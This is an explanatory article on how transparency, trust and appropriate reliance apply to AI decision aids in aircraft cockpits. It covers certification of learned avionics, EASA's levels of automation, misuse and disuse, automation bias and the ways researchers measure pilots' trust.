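# Transparency and pilots' trust in AI systems

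## AI in the cockpit and why pilots' trust matters

How far pilots should trust onboard automation is an old question in aviation human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures. It has come up again because avionics companies now build some cockpit software with machine learning, in which engineers train a program on many examples instead of writing out its rules. Regulators, pilots' associations and researchers argue that pilots will use this software well only if they can see how it reaches its results and how its makers built it. The argument applies to airline crews, helicopter crews and private pilots, though the products and the stakes differ.

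### What pilots already delegate

On a typical airline flight, the autopilot does most of the steering. It holds a heading, height and speed, or follows a route that the crew has entered in the flight management system, a computer that calculates the flight path, fuel and times. Warning systems sound an alarm when the aircraft gets too close to the ground or another aircraft, or when an engine fails. Computers also regulate the engines and, on fly-by-wire aircraft, turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. *Certified Machine Learning-Based Avionics* (2024) credits the digital computing of the 1980s with ending the need for a flight engineer, the crew member who looked after engines and systems.

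Pilots still do a lot of routine work. *Taking autonomy to new heights* (RTX, 2025) describes what happens when an air traffic controller clears a flight to a new position and altitude. The pilot listens, remembers the details or writes them down, looks up the new position by hand in the flight management system, adjusts the controls and coordinates with the co-pilot. RTX's subsidiary Collins Aerospace has an experimental flight deck in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that offers the pilot a ready-made reply to the controller and a suggested route to select. The company argues for this approach because each manual step takes time and leaves room for error.

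### Conventional and learned software

Makers of conventional avionics software start from written requirements, such as "The warning shall sound if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with the landing gear up." Programmers write code to meet each requirement, and every piece of code must trace back to some requirement. Testers run the software against each requirement and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised. If no test lowers the landing gear, the code that handles a lowered gear shows up as untested, and somebody has to add a test or explain why the code is there.

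The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. It requires more evidence the more harm a failure could do, on a scale from level E (no effect on safety) to level A (catastrophic). Software that meets the standard can still surprise a pilot, because its requirements may be unwise or the pilot may not know them. But an investigator can afterwards find the rule that caused the surprise, and an airline can teach it to pilots.

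A neural network, the most common kind of learned model in these products, contains no such rules. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic joined by numerical weights. To train one to spot aircraft, engineers feed it images in which people have marked the aircraft, compare its output with the marks, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. They may still write a requirement, such as a minimum detection rate at a given distance, but nobody writes down how the network should meet it.

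*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* explains where the established checks fail for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote it, are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, and have to get such products approved. A network's weights mean nothing to a human reader, so a particular requirement can't be linked to a particular part of the network. Structural coverage, which exposes untested behaviour in ordinary code, also stops being informative, because every input runs through the whole network and a single test case can score 100 per cent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has reached much the same view, and one of its research plans describes low-level traceability and repeatable testing as unsuited to many AI technologies.

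The remaining evidence comes from performance on data, and it covers only the conditions those data represent. John Persinos, editor of *Aircraft Value News*, writes in Aviation Today that systems trained on historical data can perform brilliantly in familiar conditions and falter in novel ones. A plain neural network gives no signal when this happens, because its output keeps the usual form and can look like any other result on the display. Engineers can add a separate check, such as run-time assurance, in which a monitor tracks the learned component in operation and a fallback takes over if the component leaves its safe limits. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, assesses this approach among several ways of containing the risk.

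The FAA distinguishes "learned" models, which engineers freeze before installation, from "learning" models, which keep changing in service. Its first approvals will concern frozen models. A frozen model always returns the same output for the same input, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that such outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". This helps engineers reproduce errors. It helps pilots much less, because they never meet exactly the same input twice and want to know whether the current weather resembles the training data closely enough.

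Pilots have never read the source code of an autopilot, so AI is not the first opaque system they have had to trust. Their confidence in conventional avionics has always been largely second-hand, because they rely on the maker and the regulator having traced the system's behaviour, and on manuals and training that pass on the result. Even the makers of a learned model cannot fully trace its behaviour, so the second-hand assurance needs a new source. The *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), acknowledges that learning from data can make a system harder to trust in critical situations.

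### What is on offer in late 2026

Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, found more than a dozen companies working on AI-related products for the cockpit. Persinos writes that AI is already aboard commercial aircraft, but he means algorithms that optimise flight paths, tune engines and flag maintenance problems. Machine-learning software that pilots consult about the safety of a flight is at a much earlier stage.

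PilotEye is probably the furthest along of these. The Zurich company Daedalean developed it with the US avionics maker Avidyne to find traffic that a pilot may miss, such as a glider that does not broadcast its position. A camera on the aircraft films the scene ahead, and a neural network can pick out gliders, birds or parachutes from only a few pixels. The system then alerts the pilot, who decides whether to turn. *Daedalean PilotEye*, a profile by the US pilots' association AOPA, reports that performance falls as visibility worsens and that Daedalean is working on infrared cameras to compensate.

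Its certification has been slow. *Situational Intelligence* (AIN, 2025) reported in June that EASA and the FAA were likely to approve it by the end of that year. According to AOPA's later profile, the product had completed two of four audits, and no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation. No approval seems to have been announced since.

Collins Aerospace chose an easier target, a function called Recommended Cruise Level that suggests the best cruising altitude. It uses a compact neural network in place of a much more demanding calculation. A poor suggestion would mostly waste fuel, and the pilot can ignore it. Bezzecchi and colleagues (Cofer works for Collins) report that the company picked the function for its low stakes, at level D, so that it and the FAA could concentrate on what evidence a neural network requires. Collins and the FAA have agreed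 on how to show that the function complies with the rules.

Other developers want to help with harder decisions. Many airlines teach a method called FORDEC, in which the crew works through the facts, options and risks before deciding, executing and checking. Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI supports this process by organising operational information, comparing the options and flagging uncertainty. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA chose it as one of ten finalists from 50 entries for a contest at its September conference in Cologne. Kairós intends the crew to be able to trace the system's reasoning and stresses that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". This description is the company's own, and conference delegates choose the winner by vote, so being a finalist is not evidence of how well crews would perform with the product in flight.

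Since 2021, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has been building a research system along similar lines, the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS). *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024) describes how it is meant to identify and evaluate alternate airports in an emergency, such as a fire in the cargo compartment. In interviews early in the project, experts, including pilots, worried that pilots might not understand the AI's results, or that interpreting them might take too much mental effort when pilots could least spare it.

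More ambitious projects are further off. In October 2026, SyberJet announced an AI assistant called SyberPilot for a new line of light jets. Flight tests of the avionics should begin in 2027, and the company hopes to certify the first aircraft in 2032 (Ryan, 2026, *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System*). Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026, and the first intended uses are documentation and pilot assistance (Aviation Week, *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*). GE Aerospace and Merlin Labs want their joint software to support flights with a single pilot and eventually with no pilot on board (Mexico Business News, *GE, Merlin Labs Team Up on AI for Reduced-Pilot Workload*).

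### Advice and automatic action

These products differ in how much they leave to the pilot. Suppose, for example, that a twin-engine airliner loses an engine at night. The rules generally require such an aircraft to land at the nearest suitable airport. The nearest one is 20 minutes away, but the wind there is gusting close to the aircraft's limit, so whether it counts as suitable is a matter of judgement. Another airport, 40 minutes away, has calm weather and a longer runway. The crew has checklists to run, a controller to talk to and passengers to inform. An AI system on the flight deck recommends the farther airport.

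EASA sorts AI systems by the relation between the system and the person using it. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, lists four levels. The right-hand column below applies them to the engine failure.

| Level | What the AI does | In the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the user and no link to a decision | Software tidies raw weather data in the background |
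| 1: augmentation and assistance | Supports a person in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | The system recommends an airport; the crew chooses and flies there |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | The system enters the new route and begins the turn; the crew can stop it |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | The system diverts and lands by itself |

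Based on their makers' descriptions, PilotEye, Recommended Cruise Level and FOR-DEC AI are all Level 1 systems. For a long time, EASA's detailed guidance went only as far as Level 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue of its concept paper on AI that also covers Level 3, including operations in which the responsible person is elsewhere or absent.

How much a system may do on its own is separate from how it was built. Conventional autopilots have acted on their own for decades. Garmin's Safety Autoland can choose an airport and land the aircraft if the pilot becomes incapacitated, and EASA and the FAA certified it for another turboprop in September 2026 (AirPro News, *EASA and FAA Certify Safety Autoland for Pilatus PC-12 PRO*, 2026). PilotEye, by contrast, relies on a neural network but does not control the aircraft.

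Pilots' trust matters most at Levels 1 and 2. At Level 1, the software affects the flight only through what the pilot does with its output, and the crew may ignore a good recommendation or follow a bad one. At Level 2, the crew must notice when an action already under way is wrong and stop it in time. Regulators often cite the human as the safeguard at both levels, but EASA cautions that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough and that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little.

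### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Everyday speech runs together three things that the diversion example keeps apart.

**Trust** is a pilot's attitude toward a system, specifically the belief or expectation that it will help achieve the pilot's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. For example, a captain who thinks the system is usually right about weather has some trust in it.

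**Trustworthiness** is a property of the system and its makers. A trustworthy system does what people rely on it to do, within limits its makers have stated. Whether the diversion software is trustworthy depends on its design, data and testing, not on the captain's opinion of it.

**Reliance** is a behaviour. The pilots rely on the system if they accept its recommendation and turn towards the farther airport, or if they let the software compare airports while they work through the engine checklist.

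Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. A captain who has little trust in the system may accept its recommendation because there is no time to work out an alternative. Another captain may trust the system but reject its recommendation of a farther airport, having judged that the wind at the nearer one is acceptable and that the rules therefore require landing there.

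Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In one version of the example, the recommendation is right because gusts at the nearer airport exceed the limit before the aircraft could land. In a second version, it is wrong. The aircraft cannot hold its cruising height on one engine and sinks into heavy icing. The model was trained on few such flights, so it overestimates the fuel that will be left on arrival at the farther airport. The display looks the same in both versions. Researchers call it misuse if the crew accepts the recommendation in the icing case, and disuse if the crew rejects it in the gust case. Calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, is supposed to protect against both.

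The case for openness is that it leads to trust, and that trust leads to good use. Bezzecchi and colleagues, summarising EASA's guidance, call explanations for the end user "especially critical" at Levels 1 and 2 so that people can trust the AI's assistance and use it effectively. Würfel and Flemisch want IPAS to present its results in a form that pilots can easily interpret, to foster trust and help crews understand the recommendations quickly under stress. Persinos expects pilots to learn to rely on AI appropriately if its recommendations are clearly presented and consistently accurate.

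Each of these links can fail. An explanation that the captain has no time to read will not produce trust. One that shows how few icing flights the model was trained on may well reduce trust, and on that night the crew would be better off doubting the system. The second link fails if the crew has come to trust the system over many uneventful flights and accepts the farther airport as readily in the icing case as in the other. Openness improves the outcome only if something the crew has learned about the system, before or during the flight, helps them tell the two nights apart.

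## How trust relates to appropriate reliance

### Misuse and disuse

The terms misuse and disuse come from a 1997 review of research on automation. Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote it, used misuse to mean overreliance in general and disuse to mean neglect in general, and they linked misuse to poor monitoring and biased decisions.

Overreliance and disuse have different causes. How well people monitor automation depends on their workload, on how reliable and consistent the automation is, and on how clearly it indicates its own state. Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, often because designers have not allowed for how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real engine fire occurs on one flight in 10,000, and that a detector catches every fire but gives a false alarm on one flight in 1,000. Over 10,000 flights it will sound about 11 times, and about ten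 of those alarms will be false. A crew that hears the alarm therefore has good reason to doubt it, even though false alarms occur on only 0.1 per cent of flights.

Parasuraman and Riley also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate functions without properly considering the people who must work with the automation. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so poor reliance is not always the pilot's fault.

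Misuse and disuse can describe long-term habits, such as a pilot never switching on a particular autopilot mode. For a system that gives advice, applying the terms to single recommendations is more useful because we can then count instances of each.

### A hundred diversion recommendations

Suppose an aid gives three pilots the same 100 diversion recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong. Pilot A accepts all of them. Pilot B accepts 85 of the right ones and rejects 8 of the wrong ones. Pilot C accepts 60 of the right ones and rejects 9 of the wrong ones. Each pilot scores a point for accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. The misuse rate is the share of wrong recommendations the pilot accepts, and the disuse rate is the share of right ones the pilot rejects.

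| | Pilot A | Pilot B | Pilot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 100 | 87 | 61 |
| Misuse rate | 100% (10 of 10) | 20% (2 of 10) | 10% (1 of 10) |
| Disuse rate | 0% (0 of 90) | 5.6% (5 of 90) | 33.3% (30 of 90) |
| Score | 90 | 93 | 69 |

Pilot A accepts 13 more recommendations than Pilot B but scores three points lower. An airline that ranked pilots only by acceptance would put Pilot A first, although Pilot A provides no check on the aid. Pilot C catches the most errors but rejects a third of the good advice.

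Pilot B's high score depends on which recommendations B rejects. If B had accepted 87 at random, the expected score would be only 79.6. A pilot who accepts a random share *p* of the recommendations can expect to score 90*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 10 + 80*p*. This rises with *p*, so a pilot who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones does best to accept them all. Accepting more would raise that pilot's expected score but lower Pilot B's.

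The scores also give both kinds of error equal weight, though they are rarely equally harmful. If accepting a wrong recommendation does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the totals are 10*k* for Pilot A, 2*k* + 5 for Pilot B and *k* + 30 for Pilot C. Pilot C has the lowest total only if *k* is greater than 25. Pilot A has the lowest only if *k* is below 0.625, which would make rejecting good advice worse than following bad advice. Either error mostly wastes fuel when the recommendation is a cruising altitude but could be dangerous when it is a diversion, and the ratio will vary from flight to flight. The scoring also assumes that a pilot who rejects a wrong recommendation then finds a better option. Signal detection measures, which separate a pilot's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones from the pilot's general readiness to accept them, handle some of these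 complications.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes three ways in which trust can match or fail to match a system's capability. These can help identify the kind of trust that would lead a pilot to behave like Pilot B.

**Calibration** is the overall match between trust and a system's capability. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Overtrust may lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse.

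**Resolution** is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an aid's accuracy falls from 95 to 60 per cent and the pilot's trust barely changes, that trust has poor resolution.

**Specificity** is the degree to which trust depends on the particular part of the system or the particular moment. A pilot with high functional specificity might trust the aid's comparison of the weather at two airports but doubt its fuel estimate. A pilot with high temporal specificity would trust the aid less when entering heavy icing and more when leaving it.

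Good calibration alone does little to improve the score. A fourth pilot who correctly believes that the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and therefore accepts 90 recommendations at random, would have an expected score of 82. This is well below the score of Pilot A, who trusts the aid completely, because the fourth pilot does not know which ten recommendations are wrong.

Now suppose that 13 of the 100 recommendations concern flights on one engine in heavy icing, and that the aid gets only five of those right (38 per cent) but 98 per cent of the rest. A pilot who rejects all 13 and accepts the other 87 gets the same result as Pilot B. Pilot B can therefore do this well just by knowing that the aid is weak in icing, without judging each recommendation separately.

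The experiments that Lee and See review suggest that people can partly match their trust to what a system can do. When one automatic controller in a simulated plant developed a fault, operators trusted it less but did not lose trust in similar, independent controllers. Trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually once the fault had gone, so it could lag behind the system's current ability. A small fault with erratic effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one, presumably because operators could learn to work around the constant one.

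Lee and See's advice to designers follows from this: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See also sort the information people base their trust on into three kinds. **Performance** is what the automation does, including how reliably it has done it. **Process** is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. **Purpose** is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it as intended.

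Transparency could inform all three, but operational and development transparency would contribute different things. Operational transparency is what the system shows in flight, and development transparency is what its makers disclose about how they built and tested it. The table applies this distinction to the diversion aid.

| Basis of trust | What operational transparency could offer | What development transparency could offer |
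|---|---|---|
| Performance | The aid's confidence in this recommendation | Test results for different conditions, including icing |
| Process | The factors behind the recommendation, such as wind, runway length and fuel | The type of model, the data used to train it and the inputs it leaves out |
| Purpose | A warning that the flight is outside the operational domain | The uses the designers had in mind and the limits they set |

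Pilot B's knowledge about icing could come from several cells of this table. A display could show low confidence, test results could show a high error rate, or the makers could state that they had trained the model on few flights in icing. These kinds of information reach the pilot at different times. A crew that has just lost an engine can glance at a warning but will not read a test report, so they need to learn the report's findings earlier.

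Process, or how a system works, is the hardest basis for trust to supply for a learned model, because even its makers cannot fully trace its behaviour. A list of the factors behind a recommendation gives the pilot a partial account at best. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, counts understandability among the properties that make automation trustworthy, along with "explication of intent", or telling the user what the system will do next. By this account, opacity itself makes a system less trustworthy. If trustworthiness instead means doing what people rely on a system to do, an opaque system can be very trustworthy, but the pilot will have difficulty finding that out.

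According to Lee and See, trust tends to be robust when it rests on several of the three bases and can be fragile when it rests on only one. A pilot who knows why the aid exists and roughly how it works can make sense of an occasional error, but one who knows only its track record has no other reason to trust it after it fails.

Pilots may learn what a system is for before they learn how well it performs. When experimenters gave plant operators a written description of an automatic system's purpose, the operators started with a high level of trust based on that purpose, before they had seen much of the system's performance. Manufacturers' documents could have the same effect on pilots, leading them to place trust in a system that its performance has not yet justified.

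Lee and See warn that making information available will not ensure appropriate trust. People sometimes analyse evidence, but they also judge a system by the category it belongs to ("certified avionics", for example) and by how they feel about it. In one study, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, though the photograph had no bearing on the quality of the research.

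### Why trust does not settle reliance

In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust helps shape the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Other factors also affect each step. Bender et al. (2025) likewise list trust, mental workload and self-confidence among the factors in pilots' decisions to use automation.

A heavy workload can make pilots rely on automation less or more. Sometimes setting up an automated function takes more effort than doing the job by hand, so a busy pilot leaves it off despite trusting it. At other times, the pilot lets the automation run unchecked because there are too many other things to watch. In experiments that Lee and See describe, people whose only task was to monitor an automated system detected almost all of its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed many more,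 at least when the system was highly reliable. The result held when researchers repeated the experiment with experienced pilots, and again with infrequent faults.

A crew may also reject a system's instructions because working through them has itself become a problem. In November 2010 an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, recount how the crew dealt with a flood of alerts, each with its own list of actions. The system often directed them to repeat actions they had already taken, while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. Eventually the crew set the lists aside, worked out what was still functioning, and landed safely. A crew can do this without believing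 that the individual warnings are false, because the pilots could judge which instructions made sense in combination and the automation had no means of doing so.

Self-confidence affects reliance because pilots always compare the system with an alternative, usually their own judgement. In Lee and See's review, operators tended to choose manual control when they trusted themselves more than the automation, and automatic control when their self-confidence was low. In one study, a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In another study, students were more self-confident than pilots and less inclined to hand tasks to automation, which the researchers attributed to the pilots' greater familiarity with automation.

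Company procedure can require pilots to rely on a system regardless of how much they trust it. For example, airlines require crews to follow a collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb or descend unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Lack of time can also make a crew accept advice they doubt, or ignore an aid they trust because they cannot consult it in time.

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) groups misuse and disuse of automation by cause. People may fail to recognise that they can choose between automatic and manual means, misjudge how useful each option is, or err in the choice itself. Better-calibrated trust mainly addresses the misjudgement, and won't help a pilot who has forgotten that the aid can be overruled.

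In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) found that reliance changed while trust stayed the same. They analysed data from 80 participants recruited online. Each participant looked at images of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and judged which colour was more common. An automated aid then gave its answer, and the participant could keep or change their own. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for half the participants and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other half.

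Participants rated their trust every ten trials. The experimenters defined dependence as the share of disagreements in which the participant switched to the aid's answer. Dependence followed the aid's reliability, rising by about two percentage points per block in one group and falling by about three in the other. Neither trend was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was (*p* < 0.001). Trust ratings did not differ between the groups and showed no sign of diverging (*p* = 0.74).

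People appear to have responded to the aid's accuracy without noticing it, and the disagreements themselves may explain why. When the aid is always right, a participant who disagrees with it must be wrong, and has probably found that image hard to judge. When the aid is right only half the time, many disagreements are about images that the participant judged correctly and perhaps felt surer about. Participants could therefore have switched more often with the accurate aid because they deferred when unsure, without learning anything about the aid. Holland and colleagues did not test this. Their task was also very different from flying, and a single slider is a limited measure of trust. Still, the result is a reason not to infer what pilots think of a system from how often they accept its advice.

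### Automation bias

Researchers in the 1990s found a more worrying gap between attitudes and behaviour among airline pilots. They used the term automation bias for the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction or warning without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not signal it. A pilot using a traffic detector such as PilotEye, for instance, would commit an omission error by taking the absence of an alert to mean that the sky was clear.

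Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have electronic displays in place of most dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system signaled a fire that the other indicators did not support, and nearly all the pilots shut down the engine.

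In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They understood the system's limits but did not act on this knowledge. The experimenters also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, with no significant effect. Perhaps some pilots preferred losing a healthy engine to ignoring a real fire, which would be defensible if it did not contradict their own answers.

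The fire scenario had no comparison group flying without the automated alert. Members of the same team included a comparison group in a later experiment. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, describes how 80 undergraduates tracked a moving target, watched a map and monitored gauges on a computer. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

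The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed these instructions 65 per cent of the time, and only one student never did.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it, because they gained more on the events the aid handled correctly than they lost on the others. This comparison counts every event equally, though, and in a cockpit the few events that an aid misses may matter most.

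These students estimated on average that the aid gave correct notice of events 81 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They relied on it too much even though they underrated its reliability, which is hard to explain as overtrust, at least if their estimates are a guide to their trust. A more accurate estimate would have been higher, and would have given them even less reason to look at the gauges.

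Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The review links complacency, or insufficient monitoring, to having other tasks that compete for a person's attention. Some measures do improve monitoring. In one flight simulation that Lee and See describe, people who took over a monitoring task from the automation for ten minutes were much better at detecting its failures afterwards.

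The early experiments used conventional automation, and cockpits have changed since, but the concept of automation bias has carried over to newer systems. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it broadly as the tendency to rely too much on AI systems, and considers causes in technical design and organisations as well as in users. The older, narrower definition is more useful here because it specifies that the pilot has stopped checking.

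### Trust contours

A single overall level of trust cannot produce Pilot B's choices, which depend on knowing where the system is weak. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) suggests that ordinary memory is enough for people to learn this. In its computer model, a person stores each experience with a system as a combination of the situation, the choice made and the outcome. In a new situation, the person recalls similar ones and bases an expectation on how those turned out.

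The strength of a memory in the model is ln(Σ *t*^−*d*) plus random noise, where each *t* is the time since one encounter with that experience and *d* sets how quickly memories fade. If *d* is 0.5, an encounter four days ago contributes 0.5 to the sum and one 100 days ago contributes 0.1. The model gives more weight to memories that resemble the present situation. Its estimates of an aid's reliability were comparable to people's ratings in a task where they searched images from drones.

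Under the model, uneventful flights could keep a pilot from doubting the diversion aid in icing. Those flights leave strong memories of good recommendations, which will dominate what the pilot expects of the aid unless the pilot's experience or the display marks icing as a different kind of situation. A cue that distinguishes the icing flight would give those memories less weight, but only if the pilot had learned what the cue meant.

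Air traffic controllers seem to have learned such distinctions. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and spoke with 12 controllers and with instructors. Controllers use software that predicts when aircraft may come too close together. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts one tool showed when an aircraft was due to climb were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding them out. Another called the tool "spot on" 90 per cent of the time but recognised situations in which it had caught them out before.

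Procter and Rouncefield describe this knowledge as a set of "trust contours", by analogy with the lines on a map. Trust is higher in some regions than in others, and a competent controller knows roughly where the boundaries are. On this view, a controller's average level of trust in the tool is little help in identifying when to be wary of it. They conclude that AI tools need not be perfectly dependable to be useful, as long as their users can recognise when to be wary and know what to do instead.

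Controllers draw these contours partly from their own experience and partly from one another. They work in groups called watches, whose members work the same shifts and swap tips about the tools, and different watches use the same equipment somewhat differently. Controllers also need to revise the contours as tools and conditions change. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) make a related argument about more capable automation, that it is better to support a continuing process of trusting than to aim for one correct level of trust.

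The UK study shows how controllers talk about their tools and work with them. It does not measure how often they dismiss a real conflict as spurious, so they may be wrong about when to trust some of those tools. Pilots would find it harder to learn when to trust theirs. A controller sees enough spurious conflict alerts to recognise the pattern and has colleagues in the room who have seen them too. An airline pilot may never lose an engine in heavy icing during a whole career, and cannot learn by trial and error that the diversion aid performs badly in those conditions.

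## How trust and reliance are measured

Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to infer it from what pilots report, what they do or how their bodies respond. Reliance is easier to observe, but a record of accepted recommendations does not show why a pilot accepted them. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), Kohn, de Visser and colleagues found 30 measures in use. Researchers most often wrote their own questions for a single study, which makes results hard to compare.

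### Questionnaires

The most widely used published questionnaire appeared in a journal in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) had already described how it was built. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics helped the researchers assemble a list of 96 words connected with trust. Another 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. Then 30 more people, ten of whom were asked to think about automated systems, compared the words on a shorter list with one another. The researchers grouped the words that people judged to be similar and wrote a statement for each of 12 groups.

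Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system". To get a single score, researchers reverse the ratings for the distrust statements and average all 12.

Nobody had to use an automated system during this work, so Jian and colleagues asked for a further test of whether people rate a system lower and use it less when it gets worse. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested the effect on ratings. Participants read a short description of an AI product, such as a self-driving car, that performed well or badly, and their trust scores were much higher when it performed well. The scores also predicted how willing participants said they were to use the product, but nobody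 actually used one. The same researchers tested a version with only three statements, which cover respondents' confidence in the system, its reliability and whether they can trust it. This version gave similar results, and a pilot could complete it between two phases of a simulated flight.

Researchers disagree about whether trust and distrust belong in one score. Jian and colleagues treated them as opposites because the words people linked most strongly to trust were those they linked least to distrust (a correlation of about −0.95). Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 participants observe and rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and found that the answers formed two dimensions. Both results can be true, because the first is about the meanings of words and the second is about people's views of a system. If trust and distrust are averaged into one score,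 a pilot who trusts a diversion aid's weather comparison but not its fuel estimate would land in the middle of the scale, along with pilots who have no strong view of either. However, the two dimensions could be an artefact of mixing positive and negative statements in the questionnaire, as *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* acknowledges.

The wording of the 12-item questionnaire may also bias answers. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested for this in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, and Kohn and colleagues list a bias towards positive answers among the questionnaire's weaknesses.

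Another problem for studies of transparency is that some trust questionnaires include questions about it. Moritz Körber's 19-item questionnaire, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), includes both "The system state was always clear to me" and "The developers are trustworthy". Researchers can score its five parts separately or combine them into one total. If a new display made the system's state clearer, the total would rise even if pilots expected no better results from the system. An experimenter who used the total to show that transparency increases trust would partly be counting transparency as trust.

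### Ratings during a task

A questionnaire after a flight gives one score for trust, which may have changed several times during the flight. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* warns that faulty memory and knowledge of the outcome can also distort such ratings. A crew that followed bad advice and landed safely anyway might remember trusting the aid more than they did at the time.

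Researchers can instead collect short ratings during the task. In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset on people in a simulated self-driving car, participants rated their trust ten times during one drive and seven times during another, and completed a longer questionnaire before and after the study. Kohn and colleagues describe an even simpler method, in which people report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. With enough ratings, researchers can compare changes in trust with changes in the system's reliability and see how long trust takes to change after a fault.

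Each rating interrupts the task, though, and interruptions can make people perform worse. A question about trust might also remind a pilot to check the aid, which would change the behaviour the experimenters want to observe.

### What pilots do

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of recommendations that a pilot accepts. But it also counts cases where the pilot would have chosen the same airport without the aid. Experimenters can exclude these by asking for the pilot's own choice first and counting only changes of mind, as Holland and colleagues did in their task with coloured squares. However, a crew on a real flight would not normally record a choice before looking at the aid, and doing so might make them think harder or stick to their first idea.

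Researchers can also count how often pilots check the information behind a recommendation. They usually read checking as a sign of distrust, but people also check more when it is easy or when they have little else to do. Some experimenters therefore make checking less convenient, for example by adding a 30-second delay. The timing of the checks matters more than their number for judging whether reliance is appropriate. A pilot who checks the fuel figures in icing but accepts most other recommendations without checking may understand where the aid is weak.

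When a system acts by itself, taking over is the equivalent of rejecting advice. Kohn and colleagues report that people are reluctant to switch between automatic and manual control, so a takeover suggests distrust strong enough to overcome that reluctance. A busy pilot may distrust the system just as much but have no time to take over.

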